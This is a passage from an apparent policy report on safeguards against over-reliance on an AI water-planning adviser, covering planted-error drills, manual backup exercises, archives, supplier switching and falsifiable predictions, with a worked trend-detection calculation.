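The paper reports no trials of the drills, which it compares to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), tested training based on such emails on more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system over eight months. Trained employees fell for the fake emails only about 2 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Drills may therefore measure over-reliance better than they reduce it.

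Planted errors might also help by making errors less rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated luggage for tools. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30 per cent when only one bag in a hundred did. An official checking an AI system that is right 99 times in 100 is in much the same position as the searchers who rarely saw a tool. Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags partly to keep screeners alert.

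To find out whether it depends on the system, the ministry has to work without it. Staff could do this safely by reworking an old day's allocations by hand while the live system kept running. Four such days a year for 20 officials would take 80 working days in total, less than 2 per cent of their time.

Research on airline pilots suggests which skills the exercises should cover. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If planners are similar, they will benefit more from practising how to spot a figure that makes no sense than from practising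 the arithmetic of water allocation.

A backup can do less than the system it replaces. The US Federal Aviation Administration is closing about a third of its 896 ground radio beacons because most aircraft now use satellite navigation. It plans to keep enough that any aircraft that loses GPS over the mainland will be within 100 nautical miles of an airport where it can land without GPS. The ministry could set a similar minimum, such as drinking water for every town within two days and a simple ration for farms within ten.

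A backup can fail even when it is practised regularly. American hospitals typically run their emergency generators every month. When Hurricane Sandy flooded New York in October 2012, Bellevue Hospital's generators were safe on the 13th floor, but their fuel pumps were in the basement. Soldiers and staff carried fuel up the stairs, and the hospital eventually had to evacuate its patients. Someone who traced the fuel line might have found this weakness, which a monthly test in dry conditions could not reveal.

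All these comparisons fail for the same reason. A pilot finds out within the hour whether he has reached the runway, and a generator test shows whether the generator runs. An exercise can show that the ministry is able to produce a water plan without AI in sixty days, but not that the plan is good.

### Offline archives

An offline archive helps people who lose their connection or their AI supplier. A dated copy also helps guard against the spread of errors. For example, it preserves the original figure from an aquifer survey even if twenty later documents repeat a wrong one. Storage is cheap, but somebody has to keep the copy readable. The BBC put a survey of British life on laser discs in 1986, and within about fifteen years hardly any working machines could read them.

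The Svalbard seed vault in Norway is a reserve that people have had to use. Researchers who lost access to their seed bank near Aleppo during the Syrian war withdrew duplicates from 2015 onwards, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later sent fresh seed back to the vault. The duplicates were useful because the researchers still knew how to grow them. Similarly, an archive of hydrology would be of little use to a country without hydrologists, at least until it had trained some.

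### Funding human-made knowledge

Marchal and colleagues want governments and companies to support the academics, librarians, editors, journalists and teachers who produce and check knowledge. Such support addresses the decline in what people contribute when AI answers their questions. It also avoids the main drawback of deliberately making AI advice less precise, which is that people have to accept worse answers.

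The evidence that such funding would prevent knowledge collapse is mostly theoretical, but weather forecasting offers a practical reason to provide it. Leading AI weather models learned from ERA5, a public record of past weather that European scientists assembled from decades of observations. Without that work, the models would have had much less to learn from. Similarly, a ministry that stops measuring its wells to pay for an AI adviser will know less itself and get worse advice.

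Public funding can go to the wrong things or end after an election. Whoever decides which records belong in a "sanctuary" also has a good deal of power. Marchal and colleagues propose that local and global groups of institutions maintain the collections, and that communities have a say in how AI systems use their knowledge. This might reduce the danger of a single official version, but make decisions slower.

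### The right to change supplier

A right to switch suppliers protects customers whose supplier fails, raises its prices or gets worse. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a legal right to switch and to take their data with them. From January 2027, suppliers may not charge for the switch itself. Whether an AI adviser counts as a cloud service will depend on how the supplier sells it.

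During Fable 5's 19 days offline, customers could use other models, so switching can work at short notice for people who have not used a system for long. A ministry that had used one system for ten years would find switching harder. It could take its documents to the new supplier, but its staff's experience of where the old system tended to go wrong would not carry over. Running a second system on a sample of its work every year would preserve some of that experience, and would require a second subscription and some staff time.

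### When safeguards withhold good advice

All these safeguards take time or money, and some prevent people from getting helpful answers. One member of the expert panel in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* objected to judging safeguards by their cost at all, because "in Nuclear safety, we do not cut down on cost", but nuclear regulators do weigh costs. Delay can also kill people. For example, a parent asking about a child's fever at night needs an answer sooner than a committee could review it.

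A milder restriction is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people decide for themselves first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the most effective ones the worst ratings. A company competing for users therefore has little reason to adopt them, but a ministry buying a system for its own staff could require them for the few decisions that would be hard to reverse.

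### Safeguards for a thirty-year plan

Source links, planted errors and second readers mostly improve individual decisions. Archives, working hydrologists and public measurements help with long-term plans because they last long enough for someone to check, ten years later, what the planners assumed and whether it was true. The right to switch supplier helps keep the advice coming over that period but does not ensure its quality.

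Marchal and colleagues' most useful idea for planning is that a system's output should include what would prove it wrong. The ministry could require every important figure in the plan to come with a prediction that people can check early. For example, if the refill figure is right, the water level in certain unused observation wells should stay steady on average.

Suppose the figure is too high and the water actually falls by 17 centimetres a year, while wet and dry years move it up or down by a typical 30 centimetres. If hydrologists measure it once a year for *n* years and fit a straight line, the typical error in the yearly trend is

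$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{n(n^2-1)/12}}\ \text{centimetres}.$$

After three measurements, the error is 21 centimetres a year, too large to distinguish a fall of 17 from normal variation. After six, the error is about 7, and the fall would be hard to dismiss. The ministry would detect it about nine years before farmers noticed their wells running low. Long droughts would make the trend harder to detect, and measuring more wells would help less than one might expect, since the same weather affects them all.

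Early warning is useful only if the ministry can still change its plans, so it might build one dam now and wait six years before deciding on the second. Suppose the second dam would cost \$500 million and be useless if the refill figure were wrong, while waiting would cost \$60 million in lost harvests. If the measurements showed by then whether the figure was right, waiting would be worthwhile if the figure had more than a 12 per cent chance of being wrong. Most ministries would have trouble arguing that the chance was lower if the system had been shown to be reliable only on harvests.
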